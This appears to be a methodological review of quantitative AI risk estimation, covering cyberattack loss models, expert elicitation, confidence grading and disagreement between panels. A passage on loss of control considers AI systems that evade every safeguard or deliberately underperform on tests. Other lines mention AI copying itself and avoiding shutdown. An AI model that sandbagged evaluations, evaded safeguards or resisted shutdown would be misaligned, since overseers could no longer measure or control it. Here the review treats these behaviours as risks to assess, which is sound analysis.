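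Suppose analysts are 90% sure that each input to the $180 million estimate (the number of attempts, the overall chance of success and the cost per success) is within a factor of two of its central estimate, with errors equally likely in either direction. Multiplying all the low ends gives $22.5 million, and multiplying all the high ends gives $1.44 billion. That range is right if the errors move together. If they are independent, they will seldom all go the same way, and a simulation would give a narrower 90% range of about $54 million to $598 million. The average of the simulated totals would be about $235 million, above the central estimate, because the high results lie further from it than the low ones.

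The computer also has to keep each expert's answers together. Suppose one expert expects AI to have no effect, leaving 200 attempts with a 6% chance of success, while another expects 400 attempts with an 18% chance. Averaging each factor across the experts gives 300 attempts and a 12% chance, which works out to $180 million. But the experts' own totals are $60 million and $360 million, which average $210 million. The first figure is lower because it ignores that the same expert expects both more attempts and a higher chance of success. SaferAI avoids this by drawing all the factors in each run from one randomly chosen expert.

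To test the cyberattack claim, analysts would calculate losses in every run with both the AI of 2026 and the AI of 2031, and count the runs in which losses are at least 1.5 times as high with the 2031 AI. If the median ratio is 1.4 and the 90% range extends a factor of two either way, the claim has a probability of about 43%, though a reader who saw only the median would probably call it false.

SaferAI's simulation covers the experts' uncertainty about yearly averages, so it leaves out random variation between years, such as the chance that 2031 happens to be a bad year. Murray and colleagues also warn that the method probably underestimates risk when rare, extreme losses make up much of the total, and they recommend modelling such losses separately.

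### What the nine models found

The team compared the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical AI that could do all the tasks. In October 2025, the leading systems completed 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The 2025 AI increased expected losses in seven of the nine models, with the largest increase for phishing. The hypothetical AI increased losses much further.

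In nearly all the models, the range of plausible losses also widened as AI became more capable. For the human panel's ransomware model, the distribution was so lopsided that its average exceeded three-quarters of the results. No single factor accounted for most of the uplift or most of the uncertainty across the nine models, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor to the uplift.

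Expected losses fell in the models of espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason is the simulated experts' view that current AI tools hinder skilled attackers, but the method may also have caused part of the fall. The baseline ranges often had a long tail of high values, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. Suppose a baseline cost has a 90% chance of being $1 million and a 10% chance of being $50 million, so its average is $5.9 million. If a simulated expert estimates that the cost with AI is $2 million and leaves out the tail, the most likely cost doubles but the average falls by about two-thirds. A reviewer should check whether the tail was dropped before reporting that AI reduces a risk.

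The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Their results are more useful for comparing scenarios and finding the estimates that most need improvement, although for eight of the models even the comparisons depend on simulated experts.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

If an attack has three steps and each succeeds half the time, multiplying the probabilities gives a 12.5% chance that all three succeed, but this is correct only if the steps are independent. If they always succeed or fail together, perhaps because half of companies have hardly any security and the other half cannot be breached, the chance is 50%.

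Most real cases lie in between. Suppose half of companies are weakly defended, and each step succeeds there 80% of the time, while at the other half each step succeeds 20% of the time. The average for each step is still 50%, but the chance that all three succeed is

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%

An analyst who multiplied the averages would therefore underestimate successful attacks by half.

As with Carlsmith's premises, multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each one assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded. An attacker who has completed one step is probably inside a weakly defended company, so the chance of completing the next step rises to 68%, and after two successes it rises to 76%. To simplify the task, SaferAI asks experts to assume only that the previous step succeeded. If they take this literally, they will use 68% for the third step as well, and the overall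 probability will be 23% instead of 26%. Analysts can avoid this small error by asking about an attack that "has got this far".

Dependence has the opposite effect when attackers have alternative routes. If one way into a network works 30% of the time and another works 40% of the time, an attacker who can try both gets in 58% of the time, provided the two are independent:

1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.58

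The figure could be as low as 40% if both routes work against the same careless companies. It is at most 40% if trying one route rules out the other, a case that SaferAI treats separately.

Some dependence comes from people reacting to each other. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post about SaferAI's approach, argued that attacks would become more common if they were very profitable, and that defenders would improve their defences if they lost a lot of money. He thought asking experts directly about the damage would be more informative. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. The cyber models also leave out new defences, on the assumption that attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders.

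A risk model can leave out reactions that link one input to another, but experts who estimate the total directly have to account for those reactions too, and nobody can see whether they did. Modeling every link isn't practical. Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs have ten possible pairwise correlations and ten inputs have 45. It makes sense to model the one or two links that could change the answer most, and to ask experts for a direct estimate of the total as a check.

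### Updating an expert's estimate with data

When analysts get data on one of the steps, they can combine it with an expert's earlier estimate, called the prior. If the estimate is of a probability, they can write the prior as Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a / (a + b). An expert with a prior of Beta(2, 8) expects the step to succeed 20% of the time, and is about as sure of this as someone who has seen two successes in ten attempts.

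Volunteers in an uplift study then complete the step in three out of five trials. The analysts add the three successes to a and the two failures to b, which gives Beta(5, 10), with a mean of 33%.

But trials with volunteers on a practice network are only indirect evidence about criminals. If the analysts count the trials at half weight, they add 1.5 successes and one failure. This gives Beta(3.5, 9), with a mean of 28%. At quarter weight, the mean would be 24%.

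Analysts have to choose the discount themselves, since there is no formula for it. They can use GRADE's grounds for indirectness, which here are differences in the participants, the target, the AI model and the outcome. They should write down their reasoning for each difference and ask specialists who know real attacks and didn't run the trial to challenge the proposed weight. They should set the weight before they see the results, because otherwise anyone who wants a low estimate can discount an alarming trial. In this example, giving the trial full weight instead of half would raise the estimated losses by 19%, so readers need to see both estimates.

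Discounting the trial results also doesn't correct a bias in them. It only slows the estimate's movement towards those results, and enough trials will still outweigh the prior. With 300 successes in 500 trials, half weight gives an estimate of 58%, which is too high if the practice network is much easier to break into than a real company. The analysts should first ask experts how much lower the success rate would be against a real company. If the experts say it would be half as high, the analysts enter 150 successes instead of 300, and the estimate falls to about 30%.

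The strength of the prior matters just as much. An expert with a prior of Beta(20, 80) also starts at 20%, but the five trials at full weight move that estimate only to 22%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), an earlier paper led by Jackson, suggests weighting an expert's estimate by the expert's confidence, as though the estimate were a sample of a certain size. This is convenient, but most of the experts in Cooke's studies were overconfident, and the estimates of such experts would outweigh the data. Scores on calibration questions seem a better basis for the weight. If an expert had already read about the trial, it shouldn't be added to their prior, because it would be counted twice.

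### Scenario models and Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point stands for an uncertain factor and each arrow shows that one factor affects the probability of another. In the example of weak and strong companies, "weakly defended" would be one point, with arrows to the three attack steps. If analysts learn that the first step succeeded, a computer raises the probability that the company is weakly defended from 50% to 80%, then updates the probability that each of the other steps succeeds.

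*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using such networks to decide whether an AI model is too dangerous to release. Companies often set their limits in words such as "meaningful" uplift, which are hard to test, though a few have used numbers. The developer Magic, for instance, set its cyber threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks. With a network, a regulator could estimate how likely a given model is to push the risk over a numerical limit, and update the estimate as new evidence arrives.

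| | Scenario model | Bayesian network for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How much loss does this kind of attack cause? | How likely is the risk to pass a set limit? |
| Structure | A chain of steps that ends in a loss | A web of factors that affect each other |
| Defences | Missing from SaferAI's current models | Can be factors in the network |
| New evidence | Changes the benchmark level or one estimate | Changes every connected factor |
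| Main weakness | Leaves out attacks that don't fit the scenario | Needs many probabilities that nobody has measured |

The number of probabilities experts have to supply grows quickly with the number of dependencies. A yes-or-no factor that depends on three other yes-or-no factors needs eight probabilities, one for each combination, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain a loop, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

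The two approaches overlap, since SaferAI stores each scenario as a small Bayesian network, although its networks have too few links to answer most questions apart from the overall chance of success. For the cyberattack claim, a large network would mostly contain guesses, so it seems best to start with scenario models and add a shared factor, such as the quality of a company's security, where it affects several steps.

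### The worm study

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads by itself from one machine to another. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for GovAI, estimates how much damage worms that destroy or lock data might do if AI made them easier to build. In its main scenario, an AI model that has no safeguards and that anyone can download enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop a rare and powerful type of attack tool.

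Their model is much simpler than SaferAI's. For each of five classes of attacker, they multiply the chance that the class is able to launch such a worm by the chance that someone in it is willing to. They combine the classes to get the chance of at least one attack, and multiply that by the damage. They argue that simple models tend to forecast as well as complex ones when data are sparse, and that a simple model makes it easier for readers to see which assumptions most affect the result.

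Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people to a two-wave survey. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the first wave, and thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered the second. The respondents estimated ability and willingness, while Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage themselves. They put the cost of the two worst worms of 2017 at about $1 billion and $10 billion, and assumed that a major attack today would cost between $10 billion and roughly $150 billion.

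In the model, the AI scenario adds about $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected yearly damage from the first major attack. When respondents estimated the risk directly, their median probability of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled in the AI scenario, and their median estimate of the total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These totals cover all worm attacks in the year, so they should be higher than the model's figures for the first attack.

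The groups broadly agreed about the size of the risk, but respondents disagreed sharply about whether states would launch such worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. People can therefore reach similar risk estimates from different beliefs. One person may expect many capable attackers who are mostly unwilling to act, while another may expect only a few who are eager to, and these beliefs call for different policies. Respondents also disagreed about how much it would help to put safeguards on the AI model or give defenders early access to it.

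The second wave had only four experts, so one person could shift the median considerably. Some of the experts had also commented on drafts of the report, and respondents had no chance to revise their answers after a discussion. Halstead and Righetti present the results as guides to the order of magnitude. The survey is also already somewhat dated. The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Both forecasts were made before Anthropic's Mythos model, and Halstead and Righetti now think the dates look too late.

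A reviewer can't simply add the expected damage to the losses in the cyberattack claim. A 20% yearly chance of a $10 billion attack has an expected cost of $2 billion a year, but in four years out of five the cost is zero. The worm scenario would therefore barely change the most likely losses in 2031, but it would make a very bad year more likely. The scenario also covers worldwide damage, while the claim is about the United States.

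### Checking a model without outcomes

Engineers can check flood models against past floods, but for catastrophic AI risks, as Jackson and colleagues observe, the events that would show whether a model is right are the ones it is meant to help prevent. Participants in their workshop suggested several partial checks, described in a report published in September 2026.

In a sensitivity analysis, analysts change one input at a time and see how much the answer changes. In the $180 million example, suppose the probability of the last step could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45. The loss then ranges from $158 million to $203 million. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 100 to 900, the loss ranges from $60 million to $540 million. Analysts should therefore work on the estimate of attempts first. But a stable answer may still be wrong, because a sensitivity analysis tests only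 the inputs the model includes.

Back-testing means feeding a model past conditions and comparing its output with what happened. Analysts can try this on total cybercrime losses, but they need to know what past losses were. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* examined 27 estimates before building its own from three independent sources. A model that matches one of the 27 may miss the others by a wide margin, so analysts should choose which estimate to compare against before they run the test.

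Testing one part of a risk model is often easier than testing the whole. Analysts can publish their model's prediction for an uplift study before the study reports its results. If they predict that AI will raise the success rate of a step from 40% to 70% and the study finds 45%, they know which estimate to revise. They can't then count the revised model's better fit to that result as a successful test. Murray and colleagues hope to make such predictions. One of their models also implies that once AI can complete every BountyBench task, a certain kind of ransomware attack will increase enough that security firms should notice. It would be harder to establish that AI caused the increase, because criminals' habits are changing at the same time.

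*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* adds checks on a model's structure. Specialists can examine whether the model's links match known attack patterns and whether an important factor is missing. They should also look at who supplied the data, since security companies may exaggerate the threats their products address.

Many workshop participants favoured keeping several models side by side. Climate and disease researchers do this, and some weight each model by the accuracy of its past predictions. AI risk models have no such record yet, so any weights would depend on judgment, and it seems more honest to show the results separately. Different models can also support the same decision even when their totals differ. If one model estimates losses of $2 billion and another $20 billion, but faster software repairs prevent more damage than staff training in both, a government has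 some reason to start with repairs. That reason is weaker if both models rely on the same incident data or the same experts.

### Harms outside the modelled scenarios

Workshop participants worried that adding up modelled scenarios gives only a lower bound on the risk, because nobody can model every way AI might cause harm. SaferAI uses only nine scenarios, and its selection rules favour attacks that have happened before. According to Jackson and colleagues, a lower bound may be good enough for choosing between safeguards, but a regulator deciding whether a risk is tolerable needs an upper bound.

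The sum may not even be a lower bound, because the estimates for the included scenarios could be too high. Some of SaferAI's assumptions push them up, since its models give attackers unrestricted access to the AI and leave out any new defences. Other features, such as the treatment of extreme losses, push the estimates down. A reviewer should list the known omissions and the likely direction of each error, then compare the sum with experts' direct estimates of total losses. If the scenarios add up to $20 billion and the experts estimate $50 billion, the reviewer can ask the experts what makes up the other $30 billion.

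Murray and colleagues believe their method also applies to loss of control, though they note that a baseline without AI works differently there. The risk doesn't exist without AI, so analysts can't express it as a multiple of the baseline. Analysts also have no established list of steps like the one for cyberattacks, and no history they could use to draw one up. They have to take the steps from a theoretical argument, such as Carlsmith's six premises.

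Dependence is especially important in this case. Suppose a developer has five safeguards, each of which would fail to stop a dangerous AI system 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases. But if there is a 5% chance that the system can recognise and evade all of them, the risk is at least 5%, or 5,000 times as high. Murray and colleagues describe a similar problem with test results. If AI systems deliberately underperform, or testers don't bring out the systems' full abilities, every risk model that relies on those tests will underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such a failure to outweigh any other input, so a model of loss of control should include it as a separate factor.

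## Grading confidence and reporting disagreement

A risk model can estimate losses to the nearest million dollars whether its inputs came from insurance records or from guesses. Reviewers therefore need to report both how probable each conclusion is and how much confidence the evidence behind that probability deserves.

Confidence in an estimate is high when good new evidence probably wouldn't move it far. Suppose an insurer's records show that one kind of attack hit 100 of 1,000 companies last year, a rate of 10%. A newer kind of attack has no records. A panel's best guess for it is also 10%, but the panel is only about as sure as someone who has seen one hit among ten companies. New studies then find 20 hits among 100 companies for each kind. The first estimate rises to 10.9% (120 out of 1,100) and the second to 19.1% (21 out of 110). Both estimates started at 10%, but the first deserved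 much more confidence.

### GRADE for models, arguments and forecasts

GRADE's starting levels cover trials and observational studies, so guideline writers long had no agreed way to rate a model. Egger, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Developing WHO guidelines*, found that 42 of 185 World Health Organization guidelines referred to modelling studies, but that their writers had rarely assessed those studies formally. Egger and colleagues proposed making models a third category, which starts at low certainty and can move up or down.

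Most of GRADE's usual considerations, including indirectness and imprecision, still apply to models. Egger and colleagues replace risk of bias with "credibility", which covers how the modellers framed the problem, the model's structure and inputs, its treatment of uncertainty, and any checks against real outcomes. People other than the modellers should help judge credibility, and summaries should show modelled outcomes separately from observed ones. Egger and colleagues advise against basing a recommendation on a model whose predictions vary widely over plausible inputs. That would rule out relying on most AI risk models for recommendations, including Carlsmith's argument, whose total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

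In their review of breast cancer screening, *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening*, Canelo-Aybar, Posso and colleagues (2021) instead started each model at the lowest certainty among its main inputs. The review included 11 modelling studies, one trial and 13 observational studies. The overall certainty was very low for every comparison, but the reviewers still concluded that screening every two years was probably best for women aged 50 to 69.

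The weakest-input rule seems better for AI risk, because it prevents a sophisticated simulation from raising the rating of the guesses that go into it. A model of cyberattack losses that depends on elicited probabilities would start at very low. So would nearly everything else in the review, and reviewers still have to tell good evidence from bad within that level. They can ask four further questions:

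- Would the conclusion survive if the most disputed premise were false?
- Do the forecasters have a good record on similar questions over a similar period?
- Do methods that share neither data nor experts give similar answers?
- How far does the result move when the inputs vary within plausible limits?

It also helps to rate confidence in the direction of an effect separately from confidence in its size. Reviewers may be fairly confident that better AI will increase the number of attacks while having almost no idea whether the increase will be 10% or 300%.

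### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rates probability and confidence separately. Its likelihood scale defines ordinary terms as probability ranges. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "about as likely as not" 33% to 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The IPCC rates confidence on five levels, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how well different lines of evidence agree.

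The second scale suits AI risk better than GRADE does, because its ratings reflect both study design and agreement between theory, models and expert judgment. However, reviewers should check for shared sources before raising a rating because of agreement.

### The ice-sheet elicitation

Climate scientists faced a problem much like that of AI risk when they tried to predict how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. Satellite records cover only about 25 years, and models represent some important processes poorly. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used Cooke's classical model. In 2018 they held a two-day workshop in the United States and another in the United Kingdom, with 22 experts in all.

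The experts estimated snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and the discharge of ice into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, under two levels of warming and at four dates up to 2300. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reprints one of the questions, which asks for 5%, 50% and 95% values in millimetres of sea-level rise.

The experts also estimated how far the processes depend on each other, including at the extremes. For example, if Greenland's discharge turns out to be above an expert's 95% value, the chance that its runoff does too may be well over 5%. Taking account of such links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. These are the results for the three ice sheets together:

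| Warming by 2100 | Median rise by 2100 | 17% to 83% range | 5% to 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 12 to 53 cm | 3 to 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 22 to 112 cm | 7 to 178 cm |

With other sources added, such as the expansion of warming seawater, the 90% range for total sea level rise by 2100 in the warmer scenario extended above two metres, more than twice the upper figure in the IPCC's previous assessment. By 2200, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets alone was 7.5 metres.

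The worst outcomes also had a different main cause from the average one, which a planner who looked only at the average would miss. Greenland contributed about half of the average rise in the warmer scenario (33 of 67 cm), but in the worst tenth of outcomes West Antarctica contributed about half (95 of 194 cm).

Ice-sheet models had improved a good deal since an earlier elicitation by Bamber and Aspinall, but the experts' ranges had widened. Researchers had identified new processes that might speed up or slow ice loss, but had not established how strong they were. AI risk estimates may well widen in the same way, so a wider range in a later report isn't necessarily a sign of worse work.

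### How the IPCC used it

The main sea-level projections in the IPCC's sixth assessment included only processes that scientists could quantify with at least medium confidence. The IPCC also showed projections elicited from experts and projections that include the rapid collapse of ice cliffs, but shaded both lightly to mark low confidence. It described the spread between these sets as "deep uncertainty", which arises because experts disagree about how ice sheets behave and which probability distributions to use.

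The assessment also included a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", in which unstable ice adds more than a metre to the rise by 2100 if emissions are high. An IPCC chart that runs to 2300 shows this as a dashed line outside the likely range of 1.7 to 6.8 metres for very high emissions. The IPCC explained that it can't rule out these ice processes, but has too little confidence in the projections to include them in that range.

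Some researchers worry that readers will overlook results presented like this. According to the University of Bristol, Aspinall, one of Bamber's co-authors, had said of the previous assessment that looking only at the "likely" range may mislead decision-makers about the true risks. Van de Wal (2022) describes the opposite danger, that a full probability distribution relying on a single study for Antarctica implies more confidence than the physics justifies. Horton and Grandey developed a way to combine projections from models and experts in one distribution because, they report, planners find it very hard to choose between the two.

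For AI risk, the IPCC's approach looks better than a combined distribution, because readers can see which part of the range depends on judgment. Reviewers should put the high-impact result in the summary, since few people will look for it in an appendix. Estimates of loss of control would also deserve less confidence than the ice-sheet study received, because Bamber's experts could answer calibration questions from their own field and had physical models to compare with their estimates.

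### A summary table for the cyberattack claim

Each row of a summary table should give the estimate, the kind of evidence behind it and the confidence in it. This table uses results from earlier in the review and the FBI figure for 2025 that the Forecasting Research Institute cites.

| Finding | Evidence | Estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current losses | Reports to the FBI | Nearly $21 billion in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022 | High for reported losses, low for all losses |
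| AI's abilities in 2031 | Trends and forecasts | Well above those of 2026 | High on direction, low on amount |
| Reported losses in 2031 | Expert forecasts | $46 billion with slow AI progress, $70 billion with rapid progress | Low |
| Effect of AI available in October 2025 | Nine risk models, mostly using simulated experts | Higher expected losses in seven of the nine | Low on direction, very low on size |
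| Destructive worms built with AI | Simple model and a small survey | $1 billion to $10 billion a year in added expected damage worldwide | Very low |
| Defenders' response | Arguments | None | Very low |
| **Losses in 2031 at least 50% higher than with 2026 AI** | Indirect forecasts and the reviewer's judgment | **20% to 50% probability** | **Very low** |

No panel has answered the exact question in the last row. The nearest forecasts imply an effect of about 23%, but they compare rapid AI progress with slow progress rather than with none, so the true effect could be much larger. Someone who expects defenders to benefit most from AI could argue for a probability below 20%. Confidence is very low because nobody can observe the comparison the claim depends on.

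The forecast row should also show the spread. The median expert gives a one-in-four chance that reported losses will reach $93 billion or more in 2031 if AI progress is rapid.

### When two panels seem to disagree

Experts in the MIT-led Delphi study and on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered very different questions about AI catastrophe. The Delphi experts gave an average 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years, while the panel's median expert gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030.

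| | MIT-led Delphi | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe means | Over a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years (about 800 million people) |
| Respondents | Specialists in AI risk | Experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy |
| Period | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Up to 2030, asked in mid-2026 |
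| Summary figure | Average | Median |

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their more lenient definition makes it hard to compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments. The top level of the severity scale published by MIT FutureTech runs from a million deaths to a threat to humanity's existence.

Reviewers can estimate how much of the gap comes from the definition if one panel has also answered a question close to the other's. In the survey that produced the 0.3%, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. That implies roughly

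0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 15%

by 2031. The same panel's answer therefore rises about fiftyfold with the change of definition, which leaves a factor of about 1.4 between 15% and 21.5%.

The two questions cover different harms, so we can't conclude that the panels almost agree. An accident that kills 60 people counts towards the 15% but is far below the Delphi's threshold, so the panel would presumably give the Delphi's version a lower probability. But the Delphi also counts harms such as the loss of democracy, which the panel's question leaves out. The difference in belief could be several times larger than 1.4, but is probably much smaller than 70.

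Reviewers can reliably find out whether two panels disagree or were just asked differently worded questions by putting both questions to a few people from each panel. If everyone's answers change with the definition in the same way, most of the gap comes from wording. If the two groups still differ on the same question, the disagreement is real, and reviewers can ask for the reasons.

Headlines make such confusion more likely. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the Delphi, opens with the finding that 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and defines catastrophe only further down. The full paper explains that 10% is just a reference level for comparing the risks, and that small changes to the severity scale could move some of them across it. Yet its discussion also says that many risk frameworks would consider a 10% chance of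 catastrophe intolerable. Before applying a tolerability limit to these figures, a regulator should check that it was written for harms of the same size.

### Sceptics and concerned experts

Some disagreements remain even after everyone has answered the same question. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a project that brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 people concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

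For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. Each estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate before | 0.10% | 25% |
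| Median estimate after | 0.12% | 20% |

Little of the small change in estimates came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best short-term questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce a typical pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

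The groups differed much more about the long term. Both thought AI would very probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

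Different starting points underlay these disagreements. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived, and was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, such as a large fall in population or well-being, the median was 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. These medians are close, but the question changed both the period and the outcome, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

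There were few participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly, so the results don't show how opinion divides among experts in general. The groups disagreed mainly about the speed of change and the value of theoretical arguments. The results suggest that a review should report what such groups disagree about, so that readers know what to investigate.

### The case against a single probability

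Some critics object to asking for a probability at all. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford questions the habit of exchanging estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. He points out that people often make predictions to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation.

Harford also argues that an accurate forecast can still be useless for a decision. He retells a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave too little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Likewise, a government couldn't work out from a correct 5% probability of an AI catastrophe whether to prepare for engineered diseases or for AI systems that resist shutdown.

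Lohn (2026) raises a more technical objection in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He argues that probability represents randomness well but ignorance badly, and that most uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three.

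| Measure | What it describes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The evidence that a star will come up | 1/6, for the one side that certainly has a star |
| Plausibility | What remains after removing the evidence against a star | 4/6, since only two sides are certainly blank |
| Ignorance | The gap between the two | 3/6, for the three unseen sides |
| Probability | An estimate from the sides you have seen | 1/3 |

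For an AI catastrophe, Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and the probability is

C / (C + N)

This allows people with very different probabilities to have the same belief. Lohn uses the starting estimates from the project with sceptics and concerned experts, which differed by a factor of 250:

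| | C | N | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned expert | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.9% |

In this example, they agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim that the real participants thought this way, and their reasons suggest that their beliefs differed too.

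The distinction also affects how analysts combine estimates. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%, because each has some evidence for it and neither has any against it. If the rest is belief that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2%. An analyst who asked each expert for only one number couldn't tell which figure was right.

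Lohn admits that different rules for combining such answers can give very different and sometimes paradoxical results. Experts also have less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability, and all three are attempts to quantify things nobody can measure.

Another weakness is that plausibility is highest where people know least. A new scenario could score close to 100% because nobody has had time to find evidence against it. Lohn thinks large plausibility figures may prompt stronger policies, but a government can't use them to rank dangers if every unstudied danger scores near the top. The formula for probability is also very sensitive when ignorance is high. The concerned expert's 25% comes from just 0.2% of the total, and raising N from 0.0015 to 0.0045 would cut it to 10%.

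### Why reports still need numbers

Anyone who makes a decision about a risk takes a position on its probability, even without stating one. Suppose a government can spend $2 billion on a safeguard that would halve the chance of a $100 billion loss. Judged on expected cost alone, the safeguard is worth buying if the probability of the loss, p, satisfies

0.5 × p × $100 billion > $2 billion

which means that p is above 4%. A minister who refuses to estimate p but rejects the safeguard has in effect judged that p is below 4%. A belief of 0.05% and a plausibility of 99.9% wouldn't settle the matter, because 4% lies between them.

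The calculation also shows how precise the estimate needs to be. If one group of experts estimates 8% and another 30%, and both figures justify the safeguard, the government can buy it without settling the disagreement. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project similarly argued that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

Describing disagreement only in words can hide how large it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, relies mostly on words. It describes several plausible paths for AI progress up to 2030, in which progress slows, continues or speeds up. On loss of control, it reports that experts disagree and gives no overall probability. This avoids false precision, and such a large group would have struggled to agree on one figure. But "experts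 disagree" could mean that estimates range from 1% to 3% or from 0.1% to 25%, and those ranges call for different responses.

Lohn would keep the probability, but he recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Reviewers should adopt these questions, which are easy to ask and would have helped in both panels above. The full mathematics of belief and plausibility seems less useful for now, because the results depend so much on which rule the analyst chooses. Harford's objection calls for a different remedy, which is to publish the scenarios behind each number.

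### What to publish

A median and a range aren't enough for readers to check an elicitation or reuse it. The report should also include:

- **The exact questions**, with the definition of the harm next to every headline figure. If the wording or its interpretation later turns out to be wrong, the correction should show both versions.
- **Every individual answer from every round**, without names if necessary.
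- **The reasons**, linked to the answers they support, along with each person's view of the evidence for and against.
- **Dissent**, in the dissenters' own words. If one of six experts thinks the model leaves out the main danger, that objection belongs in the summary even if it hardly changes the median.
- **Dates**: when the experts answered, which AI models they knew about, and when the estimate expires.

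Reports should also identify the kind of disagreement, because more research can settle only some kinds. Saeri and colleagues note that disagreement about which groups are exposed to a risk is mostly about facts, while disagreement about who should be responsible for reducing it is mostly about values. They suggest that structured debates between opponents might resolve disagreements that their Delphi study couldn't. The 2023 project gives little reason to expect this for loss of control, though such debates can still show what the opponents disagree about.

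### When to ask again

Analysts should decide in advance what will trigger a new elicitation. Otherwise whoever dislikes the first answer can call for another, and nobody may ask again when the answer is convenient. For the cyberattack claim, the triggers could be:

- **A fixed date.** A year is probably the longest sensible interval while AI is changing this fast. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its panel's first survey in the summer of 2025 less than a year later.
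- **A surprising measurement.** If the losses that the FBI reports for 2026 are far outside the forecasts of $25 billion to $31 billion, say below $21 billion or above $40 billion, the panel should reconsider its forecasts for 2031.
- **A benchmark that AI has nearly completed**, if any of the estimates are tied to it.
- **The answer to a question that experts said would change their minds**, such as whether an evaluator finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown.
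- **A change in defences or in the law** that removes an assumption behind the estimates.

A dramatic news story shouldn't be a trigger by itself, because experts who answer in the same week may overreact to it.

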